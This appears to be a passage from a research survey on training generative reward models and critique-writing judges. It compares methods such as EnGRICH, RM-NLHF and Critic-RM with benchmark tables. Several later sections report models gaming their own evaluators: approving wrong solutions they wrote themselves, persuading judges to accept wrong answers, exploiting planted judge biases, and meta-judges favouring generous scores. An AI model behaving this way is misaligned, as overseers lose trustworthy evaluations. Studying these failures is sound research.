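The formula doesn't penalize errors about points outside the rubric. A critique that matches all four points and then invents three other faults still scores 1. Under RM-NLHF's measure, such a critique would have lower precision if the grader counted the invented faults as decisive arguments. Keypoint-F1 is therefore better at rewarding critiques for finding the important points than at preventing false claims.

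Without retries, GRPO learns nothing from a pair when all eight verdicts are wrong. If a retry earns 1.29 and the other seven judgements earn 0, the average is about 0.16. EnGRICH subtracts this average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the retry has an advantage of about +1.13 and each failure about −0.16. Training then makes the successful judgement more likely when the judge sees only the prompt and the two answers, so that it learns to do without the hints. Withholding the label reduces the risk that the judge will invent reasons for a known winner, but a rubric that describes a serious error in one answer may still reveal the winner.

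### What EnGRICH gains over earlier rewards

Li and colleagues trained two base models with EnGRICH and with their own versions of the earlier methods. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks. RC-GRPO, their name for Wang and colleagues' method, could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, whereas the other three trained methods used all 60,000.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
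|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Outcome-only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH beat outcome-only training by about 3 points with both models and had the highest score on all seven benchmarks. RM-NLHF hardly differed from outcome-only training, gaining 0.3 points with one model and losing 0.2 with the other. It also had almost no advantage when Li and colleagues used the judges to train language models. RM-NLHF scored 19.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.2 for outcome-only training and 21.4 for EnGRICH.

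This weakens the case for RM-NLHF, but doesn't refute the original results. Li and colleagues used about a third as many training pairs and different base models, and they updated only a small set of added weights. They were also comparing RM-NLHF with their own method, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Still, a process reward based on human critiques evidently doesn't guarantee a better judge.

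Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, using the Gemma model:

| Version | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with unsound critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| No guided retries | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| No process reward | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| Process reward and retries only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Rubric writer stays fixed after step 1 | 66.7 | 23.0 |

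Removing the process reward raised the share of unsound critiques the most, as its supporters would expect. But freezing the rubric writer lowered accuracy the most, to below the 67.4 of outcome-only training. The rubrics that the model learned from human critiques therefore had to keep improving during training, and on four fifths of the pairs, this improvement depended only on which verdicts matched the labels.

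This somewhat blurs the distinction between process rewards and outcome-only training. If a superficial feature predicts the label, a rubric writer can earn its reward by listing that feature as a key point. The pairs with human critiques help counter this, and Li and colleagues report that both accuracy and critique quality improved as they increased the number of such pairs from none to 12,000. EnGRICH needs far fewer human critiques than preference labels, but it still needs a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, to write the reference rubrics and teach the checker.

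### Valid critiques that differ from the reference

All of these methods can penalise a correct critique for making an unexpected argument. If a person rejects an answer for its false date and the model rejects it for an equally serious calculation error, the two critiques share no arguments. RM-NLHF would count the model's critique as unsound, and Wang and colleagues' method would give it a reward of 0.

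The measures can also penalise a critique for adding correct arguments to the fault the human found. When a human critique reports a fatal error, RM-NLHF's grader must ignore all the other human arguments. Suppose the model finds that error and adds two more decisive arguments, both correct. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5, which isn't above the threshold. A judge trained this way may learn to stop after the most important fault. That could make its critiques clearer but would make them less complete.

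Human references can be ambiguous too. The request for Tips advertisements doesn't specify whether "count limit 100" means characters or words. The annotator assumed characters, so a model that reasonably assumed words would fail to match one of the four reasons. This may help explain why even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, and the remaining 0.6 isn't a reliable measure of how often models reason unsoundly.

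Lai and colleagues think the problem is mostly theoretical, because the strongest models rarely disagree with their references. On RewardBench 2, for example, only 3.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts with extended reasoning came with unsound critiques. GPT-5 and the Gemini model that wrote the references come from different developers, so the agreement isn't limited to one family of models. But many RewardBench 2 items have a definite error for a judge to find. On HelpSteer3, which has more open-ended requests and references based on human reviews, the figure was 11.7%. People from different cultures may disagree even more about what makes an answer good, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* acknowledges that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not suit all of them.

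Another approach checks whether the reported faults are real, regardless of whether anyone else mentioned them. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs, does this for the faults its verifier reports. A valid but unexpected criticism can then earn full credit and an invented fault earns none, which Keypoint-F1 can't ensure. But the test doesn't catch omissions. A verifier could report a real but minor slip and miss the step that invalidates the proof, so its verdict still needs a separate check.

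Checking the critique suits proofs because a careful reader can usually tell whether one step follows from another. It is harder when the complaint is that a condolence message lacks warmth. There is no comparable fact to check, so the critic's reward depends on the checker's taste.

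## How self-written critiques compare with oracle critiques

A clean comparison would train the same model twice on the same preference data and change only who writes the critiques. The experiments on Critic-RM, which filters a model's own critiques using preference labels, came fairly close to this. The results favour self-written critiques, but it isn't certain that the comparison included an oracle.

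There is also a dispute about whether the critique affects the score at all. If it doesn't, it hardly matters whether the model learned to write critiques from an oracle's examples or from its own.

### Critic-RM against two older methods

Yu and colleagues re-ran two older methods with Critic-RM's preference data and starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One was Critique-out-Loud, which starts by imitating an oracle's critiques. The other was the method of Ye and colleagues, in which an outside model writes all the critiques. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with and without the safety category:

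| Reward model | All data | All data, without safety | 10% of data | 10% of data, without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 86.4 | 86.9 | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 87.3 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 87.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 89.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 90.5 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 86.6 |

With all the data included, Critic-RM beat Critique-out-Loud by 2.0 points using summaries and by 2.9 using ranking. With safety excluded, these leads shrink to 0.9 and 2.2 points, and the version using summaries is only 0.4 points ahead of Ye and colleagues' method. Critic-RM's detailed safety prompt may explain much of the difference, if the re-runs used a more general prompt.

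When trained on a tenth of the data, both versions of Critic-RM scored higher than the scalar model trained on all of it, and the re-run of Ye and colleagues' method came close. At that size, the four models with critiques were within 1.8 points of one another, and the worst of them was 4.4 points above the scalar model, so having critiques mattered more than where they came from. Much of the gain was again in safety, where the scalar model scored 73.6 and the others scored between 86.3 and 91.0.

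The order was similar on tasks unlike the training data, though the margins were small:

| Judge or reward model | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge, no further training | 71.8 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 72.0 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 73.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 74.7 | 60.2 | 66.2 |

Critique-out-Loud did no better than its starting model on QA Feedback and only slightly better on CrossEval. If a stronger teacher model wrote its training critiques, little of the teacher's ability carried over to these tasks.

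### The unnamed teacher

The first version of Yu and colleagues' study gives the data and the starting model for the re-runs but doesn't name the model that wrote the critiques. One candidate is Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the oracle that Ankner and colleagues used for the original Critique-out-Loud. It would have been a weak oracle for this purpose, because it scored 84.1 on RewardBench when used directly as a judge, barely above the 84.0 that the 70-billion-parameter student scored before any training.

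The 70-billion-parameter model may instead have written the critiques itself. Yu and colleagues think the older methods gained less because they lacked a step for improving critiques, which they call "key to achieving self-improvement in this challenging setting". "Self-improvement" would be an odd term for a model learning from a stronger teacher. If this reading is right, the table compares filtered self-written critiques with unfiltered ones, and no oracle was involved.

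The re-runs didn't filter or refine critiques as Critic-RM does, regardless of who wrote them. Critic-RM's filter also removes preference pairs that look mislabelled, and this alone improved the scalar model. Critic-RM beat its developers' implementations of two older recipes, but this comparison can't show that a model's own critiques are as good as an oracle's, because the same filter might have improved an oracle's critiques just as much.

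Critique-out-Loud beat a scalar model by 5.84 points in the original 70-billion-parameter experiment but by only 1.2 points in the re-run. Ankner and colleagues started from a base model, while Yu and colleagues started from an instruction-trained model that could already write a critique on request. The smaller gain is what one would expect if the oracle had mostly taught the base model what a critique is, though the data also differed.

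Critic-RM depends on the starting model's existing ability to write critiques. Its developers list this among its limitations, and they tested only one model. A weaker starting model might write critiques so poor that no filter would make them useful, as the harmful critiques from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model suggest.

### Critiques of reasoning problems

CriticBench tests the critiques more directly. It contains answers from 17 language models to problems in mathematics, code, common sense, and symbolic and algorithmic reasoning. The critic judges whether each answer is correct, and its judgments are scored with F1. Yu and colleagues then gave the critiques to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it revise the answers.

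| Critic | F1 of verdicts | Answers correct after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, untrained | 80.75 | 66.96 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, untrained | 86.96 | 72.02 |
| Critique-out-Loud, re-run | 81.91 | 69.56 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 88.25 | 74.33 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 87.93 | 73.87 |

Critic-RM, with 70 billion parameters, slightly outperformed a Llama model with 405 billion. This is better evidence for self-written critiques than the RewardBench scores, because a revision depends on the text of the critique and not only on a score. However, the Llama model had not been trained as a critic, while Critic-RM had been trained on preference pairs that included correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. With the same training, the larger model might well have outperformed Critic-RM.

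The results are less even by subject. In mathematics, 72 to 73% of answers were correct after revision with Critic-RM's critiques, compared with 57% with critiques from the untrained 70-billion-parameter model. On common-sense questions, about 57% were correct with Critic-RM's critiques, compared with 59% with the untrained model's and 64% with the 405-billion-parameter model's. Training a model on its own critiques seems to help with errors that a careful reader can work out, but it can't supply facts the model lacks, and the larger model's critiques still helped there.

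These figures are also evidence about which model wrote the critiques used to train the re-run of Critique-out-Loud. On algorithmic problems, the larger Llama model's verdicts had an F1 score of 87, compared with 60 for the untrained smaller model and 57 for Critique-out-Loud. If Critique-out-Loud was trained on the larger model's critiques, it gained none of that model's skill at judging these problems. Training on its own unfiltered critiques would be expected to leave its score about the same, as happened here.

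### Learning with and without a teacher

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test, because researchers can remove the teacher model and keep the rest of the training. Reinforcement learning on its own judgements improved DeepSeek-GRM about as much as imitating a much larger model's judgements did, but imitating the larger model first added 1.2 points over reinforcement learning alone.

The teacher in RM-R1 helped partly by stabilizing training, but J1 trained successfully without one, so a teacher isn't always necessary. The two studies used different models, data and penalties for drift, and any of these differences could explain why only RM-R1 needed help staying stable.

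A strong teacher's text may even be a poor choice of training data for smaller models. Mahan and colleagues' judge learned more from imitating its own correct judgements than from imitating GPT-4's. Starting with GPT-4's judgements and then switching to its own worked slightly better still, so the teacher was most useful at the start of training, as with DeepSeek-GRM.

Critiques written by people differ because they can contain information that no model has. Li and colleagues trained one baseline for EnGRICH to imitate 12,000 human critiques, with three passes through the data. They trained another using only a reward for correct verdicts, with one pass through 60,000 pairs. EnGRICH, which learns from both human critiques and the verdict reward, beat both baselines. The two baselines can't be compared fairly with each other, because the second had five times as many pairs and learned by a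 different method.

Li and colleagues' RC-GRPO baseline, which rewards the judge for giving the same reasons as a person, is a better comparison. Trained on only the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques, it matched the judge trained on 60,000 verdicts when both started from one model, and came within a point of it when both started from the other. Human reasons for a fifth of the pairs apparently made up for most of the missing labels. Alternatively, the extra labels may have added little. Training a judge on 12,000 verdicts without critiques would show which explanation is right.

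*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares the critiques of two judges, one trained only on verdicts and the other, the RM-NLHF judge, trained on human critiques as well. Both judges wrote their own critiques throughout. The RM-NLHF judge picked the best two of several answers, each judge criticised them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used each judge's critiques to write a new answer, changing only what the critiques called for. Since the same judge chose the answers in both cases, the critiques were the main difference.

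| Test | Original answers | Revised with the verdict-only judge's critiques | Revised with RM-NLHF's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 77.1 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 3.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Most of the improvement on two of the three tests also appeared with the verdict-only critiques. Selecting the best answers must account for some of that, as must the use of Gemini, a far stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter one that wrote the critiques. The extra 4.9 points on HumanEval+ amount to only eight programs. The critiques did differ noticeably in wording, though. The verdict-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and often used "comprehensive" and "clear", while the RM-NLHF judge used 4,436 and relied more on words such as "incorrect" and "unusable".

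To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the source of the critiques and the filter separately. They would train the same starting model four times on critiques of the same pairs, using its own critiques and an oracle's, each with and without filtering by preference labels. The prompts and the number of critiques would have to match across runs, and the reward head would always have to learn from critiques the model had written itself, to avoid the mismatch that Ankner and colleagues found. Comparing the two filtered runs would then measure what the oracle adds. The experiment would be worth running with both a weak and a strong starting model, and with a separate test on pairs that the starting model misjudges, since an oracle should help most there.

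### Several critiques of the same answer

A reward model that writes critiques can outperform a scalar model even if the critiques don't affect its scores, because the two models' training usually differs in other ways too. Sampling several critiques of the same answer gives some evidence of whether the critiques matter, because only the critique changes.

Suppose a right answer's reward is on average 1 higher than a wrong answer's, and each reward varies between critiques with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is normally distributed, one critique of each answer ranks the pair correctly about 76% of the time. Averaging the rewards over 16 critiques of each answer cuts the standard deviation to a quarter and raises accuracy to 99.8%. If the wrong answer's reward is instead 1 higher on average, averaging lowers accuracy from 24% to 0.2%. If the rewards hardly vary between critiques,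 averaging has almost no effect.

Ankner and colleagues averaged the rewards from up to 16 critiques. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning items rose by up to 0.70 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 points for the larger one, but the other categories didn't improve. They then sorted the reasoning items by the number of sentences in the answers, to approximate the number of reasoning steps. With the smaller model, accuracy kept improving with more critiques only when the answers had one or two sentences. On longer answers, it fell after eight critiques. Perhaps the model's critiques of a long solution tend to repeat the same mistake, which averaging reinforces. Sentence count is a crude measure, however, because many of these items are programs, which may contain hardly any sentences even when they are difficult.

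Gains this small could mean that the scores barely depend on the critiques, or that improvements on some pairs cancel losses on others. Yu and colleagues' results make the first explanation less likely, at least for mathematics. With 32 critiques of each answer, the summarising version of Critic-RM rose from 82.1 to 85.9 on RewardBench's mathematics items, and the ranking version from 83.7 to 86.6. The reward head always gives the same reward for the same text, so these changes must come from differences between critiques. The ranking of at least 3 or 4% of the mathematics pairs therefore depended on which critiques the model happened to write. On hard chat, the summarising version stayed at 77.0 and the ranking version rose only from 79.6 to 80.0.

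Ankner and colleagues' results with oracle critiques are further evidence that the reward head depends on the critiques. Accuracy fell at both model sizes when the head was trained on the oracle's critiques and tested on the model's own, a change that should have made little difference if the head did not depend on them. Training on the oracle's text also changed the rest of the network, which may account for part of the drop.

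A critique that agrees with its score is much weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues also gave Critique-out-Loud the two least-common-multiple programs, one of which never finishes. Its critique of the correct program includes the false claim that the main function doesn't call a helper function, and that program gets a reward of 0.24, against 0.60 for the broken one. But the scalar model, which writes no critique, also scored the broken program higher, by 0.34 to 0.16, so the false claim may not be why Critique-out-Loud gave the correct program the lower score.

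### Scalar and generative models of similar size

At 7 or 8 billion parameters, published scalar models still do better than generative ones that learned from verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives averages across seven benchmarks, here as percentages:

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three scalar models | 8 billion | 65.7 to 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, not trained as a judge | 7 billion | 52.1 |
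| RM-R1 and RRM, trained on verdicts | 7 billion | 57.6 and 58.9 |
| RM-NLHF, also trained on human critiques | 7 billion | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, not trained as a judge | 32 billion | 66.7 |
| RM-R1 and RRM, trained on verdicts | 32 billion | 70.4 and 70.1 |
| RM-NLHF, also trained on human critiques | 32 billion | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM, a scalar model | 70 billion | 71.8 |

The difference was largest on RewardBench 2, where the smaller RM-R1 and RRM models scored 46.8 and 50.8, while the 8-billion-parameter scalar models scored between 69.0 and 80.0. The scalar models also need less compute to run. A developer who could run only a small reward model would have little reason, on these figures, to choose one that writes critiques.

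Comparing these models' scores gives poor evidence about the critiques, because the models were trained on different data and from different starting models. The starting model alone makes a large difference. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 57.6 without any training as a judge. That was 5.4 points more than the distilled Qwen model and the same as RM-R1 after its training.

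Larger Qwen models judge better, but the table gives no sign that training them to write critiques becomes more valuable with size. The RM-NLHF paper concludes that generative models benefit more from size than scalar models do, since RM-R1 and RRM gained 11 to 13 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, whereas the 70-billion-parameter scalar model scored only about 3 points above the best small one. But the Qwen models gained 14.6 points over the same range before being trained to judge, and RM-R1's training added 5.5 points to the smaller model and 3.7 to the larger.

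Critiques do better in experiments that use the same starting model and data, though not in all of them. Reasoning before the verdict clearly helped RM-R1 but made little difference to Con-J on ordinary tests. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a trained judge was more useful for reinforcement learning when it did not reason first. The benefit seems to depend on whether the task requires reasoning and whether developers use the judge to rank answers or for reinforcement learning.

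### Changing the critique to see whether the verdict changes

All these comparisons are between whole models. A more direct test takes one finished model, changes its critique of an answer, and measures what happens to the score. For a model with a reward head, the simplest change is to exchange the critiques of the two answers:

own gap = r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)

swapped gap = r(x, y⁺, c⁻) − r(x, y⁻, c⁺)

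If the reward is roughly the sum of an answer part and a critique part, the swap reverses only the critique part. The critiques' contribution to the gap is then half the difference between the gaps before and after the swap, and the answers' contribution is half their sum. For example, if the gap is 1.0 with the model's own critiques and −0.4 after the swap, the critiques contribute 0.7 and the answers 0.3. If the gap stays at 1.0 after the swap, the critiques contribute nothing.

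A swapped critique may refer to things that the other answer doesn't contain, and the model might react to that mismatch instead of the criticism. Smaller edits avoid this. Researchers could remove the sentence that reports the decisive fault, or reverse it so that the critique calls a date right instead of wrong. As a control, they could reword the same sentence without changing its meaning. Removing or reversing the sentence should change the score, while rewording it should leave the score about the same. If rewording changes the score as much as reversing does, the reward depends on the critique's style.

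With a generative model, the experimenter would edit the critique and let the model continue from there to its verdict. The edited critique must not name the winner, because the model would probably just repeat that answer.

Even if the verdict followed every edit to the critique, that wouldn't prove the critique is useful. The model might have picked a winner before writing and then produced reasons to fit, in which case it would reach the same verdict without them. Researchers can check this by interrupting the model at several points, including before the first word, and measuring the probability of each verdict. If the most likely verdict before the first word matches the final one on 95 of 100 pairs, writing the critique can have changed accuracy by at most 5 points. This early measurement may be unreliable in a model that always writes first, so the experiment also needs a second model,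 trained from the same starting point on the same labels to judge immediately. It should learn to imitate the same critiques during training but write none when it scores. Any remaining difference in accuracy between the two models would then come from writing the critique rather than from training on critiques.

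## How far a model can improve its critiques without outside information

A critic can improve in training by using knowledge that it already had but rarely put into its critiques, or by gaining knowledge from outside. A model without a stronger teacher depends heavily on the first, which can take it only as far as its earlier training allows.

Nearly every method described so far takes in something from outside, even when the model writes all its own critiques:

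| What enters from outside | Example | What the critic can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Critique text | Critique-out-Loud, EnGRICH | Which fault matters, and why |
| Reference solution | SCRIT | What a correct solution looks like, but not where the other one goes wrong |
| Test result | CTRL | Whether the revised program works |
| Preference label | Critic-RM, LatentRM | Which answer people preferred |
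| Label known by construction | Self-Taught Evaluators | Which answer the model wrote for a different request |
| Nothing | Repeated training on the model's own scores | Only what follows from its existing judgements |

Wu also lists knowledge bases such as Wikipedia among the automated sources of reward. They could supply missing facts, but none of the methods in the table uses one.

### What one label can teach

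A label for a pair of answers has two possible values, so on average it carries at most one bit of information. If the model already gives probability p to the first answer being preferred, and that estimate is well calibrated, the label carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A person's choice between two answers gives the model one bit of information when it has no idea which is better, and about 0.63 bits on average when it is 84% sure. Saunders and colleagues point out that people often spend several minutes on a comparison to produce one bit. A critique can contain far more. Identifying the faulty line in a 20-line solution takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, before any explanation of the fault.

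Training can therefore use a label to select among the critiques a model writes, but the label doesn't supply a better critique. If each critique has a 10% chance of pointing out a false date, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one that does, and training can reinforce it. If the model never points out the date, training has no such critique to reinforce.

Training on labels can still make a rare habit more common. If one critique in 1,000 recomputes a total, only about 0.8% of groups of eight critiques will include one that does, but that is about 480 groups across 60,000 pairs. Training could lead the critic to recompute totals more often, and it would then find errors it used to miss.

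A preference label can teach a model a new fact when the two answers give different versions of it. Suppose one answer gives 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened and the other gives 1896. A model that hasn't learned the date could learn it from the label, but only if it attributes the preference to the date.

Xie and colleagues had a related problem with CTRL, whose reward is also a single pass or fail. They first tried proximal policy optimization, but its reward predictions were unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning which parts of a critique earned the reward. Training with GRPO was more reliable.

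### Faults that a model detects but leaves out

The optimistic view is that models know more than their critiques contain. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having a model write two answers to a question and choosing between them in two ways:

- **Detection.** The model estimates the probability that each answer has a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability wins.
- **Critique.** The model writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

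The gap is the quality of the answers chosen by detection minus the quality of those chosen by critique. On one measure, a random choice scores 50% and a perfect one 75%. If detection scored 65% and critiques 58%, the gap would be 7 points, which would suggest that the model detected problems it didn't state in its critiques.

The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic task in which the model looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger, so greater ability alone didn't lead them to produce the missing criticisms.

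A positive gap doesn't prove that there is a specific criticism the model could state. As Saunders and colleagues note, a model might recognise the writing style of a careless labeller and guess that the answer is flawed. The critique test is also easier in one respect, because the model can offer a doubtful criticism and rely on people to reject it if it is wrong. The models were trained only to imitate human critiques, so reinforcement learning might have closed some of the gap.

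One example from Xi and colleagues fits this hope. After the first stage of Critique-RL, which rewards correct verdicts, the critic identified an error. After the second stage, which also rewards correct revisions, it suggested a change that led to the right answer. The answer key was used to check the revision but contained no advice, so the suggestion came from the model.

*Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap for factual knowledge. A probe of a model's internal state identified correct answers better than the model's outputs did in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of fact. On average, the probe's score was 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. However, a probe may pick up information that the model can't put into words.

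The most direct recent evidence comes from a judge that could solve problems but didn't use that ability when judging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gave the judge, Qwen3-4B, wrong answers to grade-school math problems, written by a model trained to convince it. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute each answer and reject it if uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

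A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, which makes the limit about 7%. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so seeing the proposed answer strongly influenced its judgement.

This improvement required no labels or teacher, but the setting was favourable. The model that wrote the answers had to reply without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%, so the judge had an easy advantage once it worked the problem out. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

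### Models that train on their own scores

Models that judge their own answers are a harder test of the optimistic view. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model then judged a new set of its own answers.

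The model first trained on 1,630 of its own judgements, which the researchers kept only if the scores ranked the answers as people had. This raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, a gain of 13.6 points. Two further rounds of training without human rankings added 3.0 points, raising agreement to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

The model's answers also more than doubled in length, and its performance improved less in mathematics, code and reasoning than in other subjects. Yuan and colleagues think their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

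*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added direct training of the judge, which the earlier method lacked, and tested it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 11 judgements of each answer, then acted as a "meta-judge" and compared them in pairs. DPO trained it on the winning and losing judgements as well as on its answers.

The answers improved considerably. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Yuan and colleagues' method, with similar length controls, reached 35.5%. The evidence that the judge improved is much weaker. On 170 pairs, its agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 56.0% to 57.4% over four rounds, which could easily be chance. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

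The meta-judge also became biased towards generous judgements. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. A critique that finds a serious fault will usually give a lower score, so by then the training was probably selecting against criticism. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds.

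### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-training can work if a model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as

gap(f) = J(f filtered by its own scores) − J(f)

Here f is the model and J is the average quality of its answers. Suppose 40 of its 100 answers are right, and it keeps 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy is 40% across all the answers and 60% among those it kept, so the gap is 20 points. If it had kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would teach it nothing about correctness.

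On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. On factual questions, it was below one point from the start, presumably because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also can't check the answer. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller versions gained nothing.

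Repeated rounds also made the answers less varied. The models became more likely to get at least one answer right in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. They were losing rare correct answers that they failed to recognise as correct when checking their own work. If the same happened to a critic, it would lose the occasional critique that pointed out a fault missing from the others.

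These experiments used older base models and measured answers, not critiques. To improve its critiques in the same way, a model must judge critiques better than it writes them, and Critic-RM's summarising and ranking steps assume that it does. Using only one kind of check may leave some of this ability unused. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different kinds of check, the gap for the 72-billion-parameter model was 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check.

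The gap may not exist for every task. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the gap depends on the problem's difficulty and on the abilities of both the model that answers and the model that checks. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) use the gap to estimate where improvement will stop. They also found that a small amount of outside data had about the same final effect no matter when they added it.

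### How self-training strengthens existing preferences

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for self-rewarding, using a particularly simple reward: the log-probability that the model gives its own answer. A DPO-style update with this reward makes likely answers even more likely. At one setting of β, the ideal update squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model chooses between a sound and an unsound critique, the probability of the sound one changes as follows:

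| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound critique more likely at first | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Unsound critique more likely at first | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The same training makes the first model much better and the second much worse. It can improve average accuracy if the model usually favours sound critiques, but it cannot correct the cases where the model favours an unsound one.

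In experiments on logic puzzles, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that training without supervision mainly made models more confident in solutions they could already produce. The largest gains came from adding a final round with an oracle.

With enough training, the model can also learn to exploit the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to its own evaluation of its answers. Accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

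The convincing wrong answers in Zhou's study came from a similar process. Over two rounds of training on its own verdicts, Qwen3-4B's approval of its own answers rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When an answer key supplied the reward instead, approval didn't rise like this and accuracy improved slightly. The problem was smaller when the model made fewer errors. With normal reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 points after training. In a replication with Gemma, approval rose significantly in three of five runs.

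This kind of drift can happen even with human critiques. When the judge in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* learned to repeat the same criticism, its reward for matching human critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

### When the labels share an error

Random errors in preference labels slow training but don't change what it favours. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a critic that always picks the better answer will match about 90% of them, and no other rule can be expected to do better.

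Systematic errors are more harmful. Suppose people prefer the worse answer whenever it includes an impressive but invented citation, which happens in 10% of pairs. The accurate critic again matches 90% of the labels, but a critic that learns to praise invented citations matches 100%. A filter like Critic-RM's would keep the critiques that defend the citations and discard those that expose them. Labels known by construction avoid this bias but depend on the developer's assumption that the altered answer is worse.

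Researchers can study such errors by creating them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge and trained language models against it. The models learned to exploit biases towards certain wording and self-praise on both datasets, but not a bias about tone on one dataset or a bias about format on the other. Some of the affected models scored only slightly worse on general tests such as Arena-Hard, so ordinary benchmarks could miss the damage. The same approach would work for critics, since researchers would know which critiques justified a planted error.

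Labeling with several models helps only if the models make different mistakes. In Zhou's study, judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted 581 wrong answers, 55% of the total. If their errors had been independent, about 497 would have passed all three. Training a model against all three judges together made its wrong answers more convincing to a fourth judge as well.

Shared errors are most dangerous when people can't check the answers, because then they can't tell bad labels from good ones. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one. Their labellers agreed on which critique was better only about 75% of the time, even though the summaries were fairly easy to check. Having the judge answer first is also hard to apply in these cases, because the judge must be able to solve the problem and the answers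 must be easy to compare. An economic forecast or a research plan may meet neither condition.

### An experiment to separate hidden knowledge from new knowledge

To find out whether training adds knowledge, researchers would first have to measure what the critic can do before this training. They could plant one fault in each of several thousand good answers and have the model write 256 critiques of each faulty answer. They could also check whether the model rates the faulty version as more likely to contain a flaw than the original. One correct critique could be a lucky guess, so they would need to measure detection over many faults of the same kind.

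The model would name some faults in at least one critique. It would never name others, although it could detect faults of that kind, and it would show no sign of recognizing the rest. Even 256 critiques that all miss a fault don't prove that the model can't name it, since its success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

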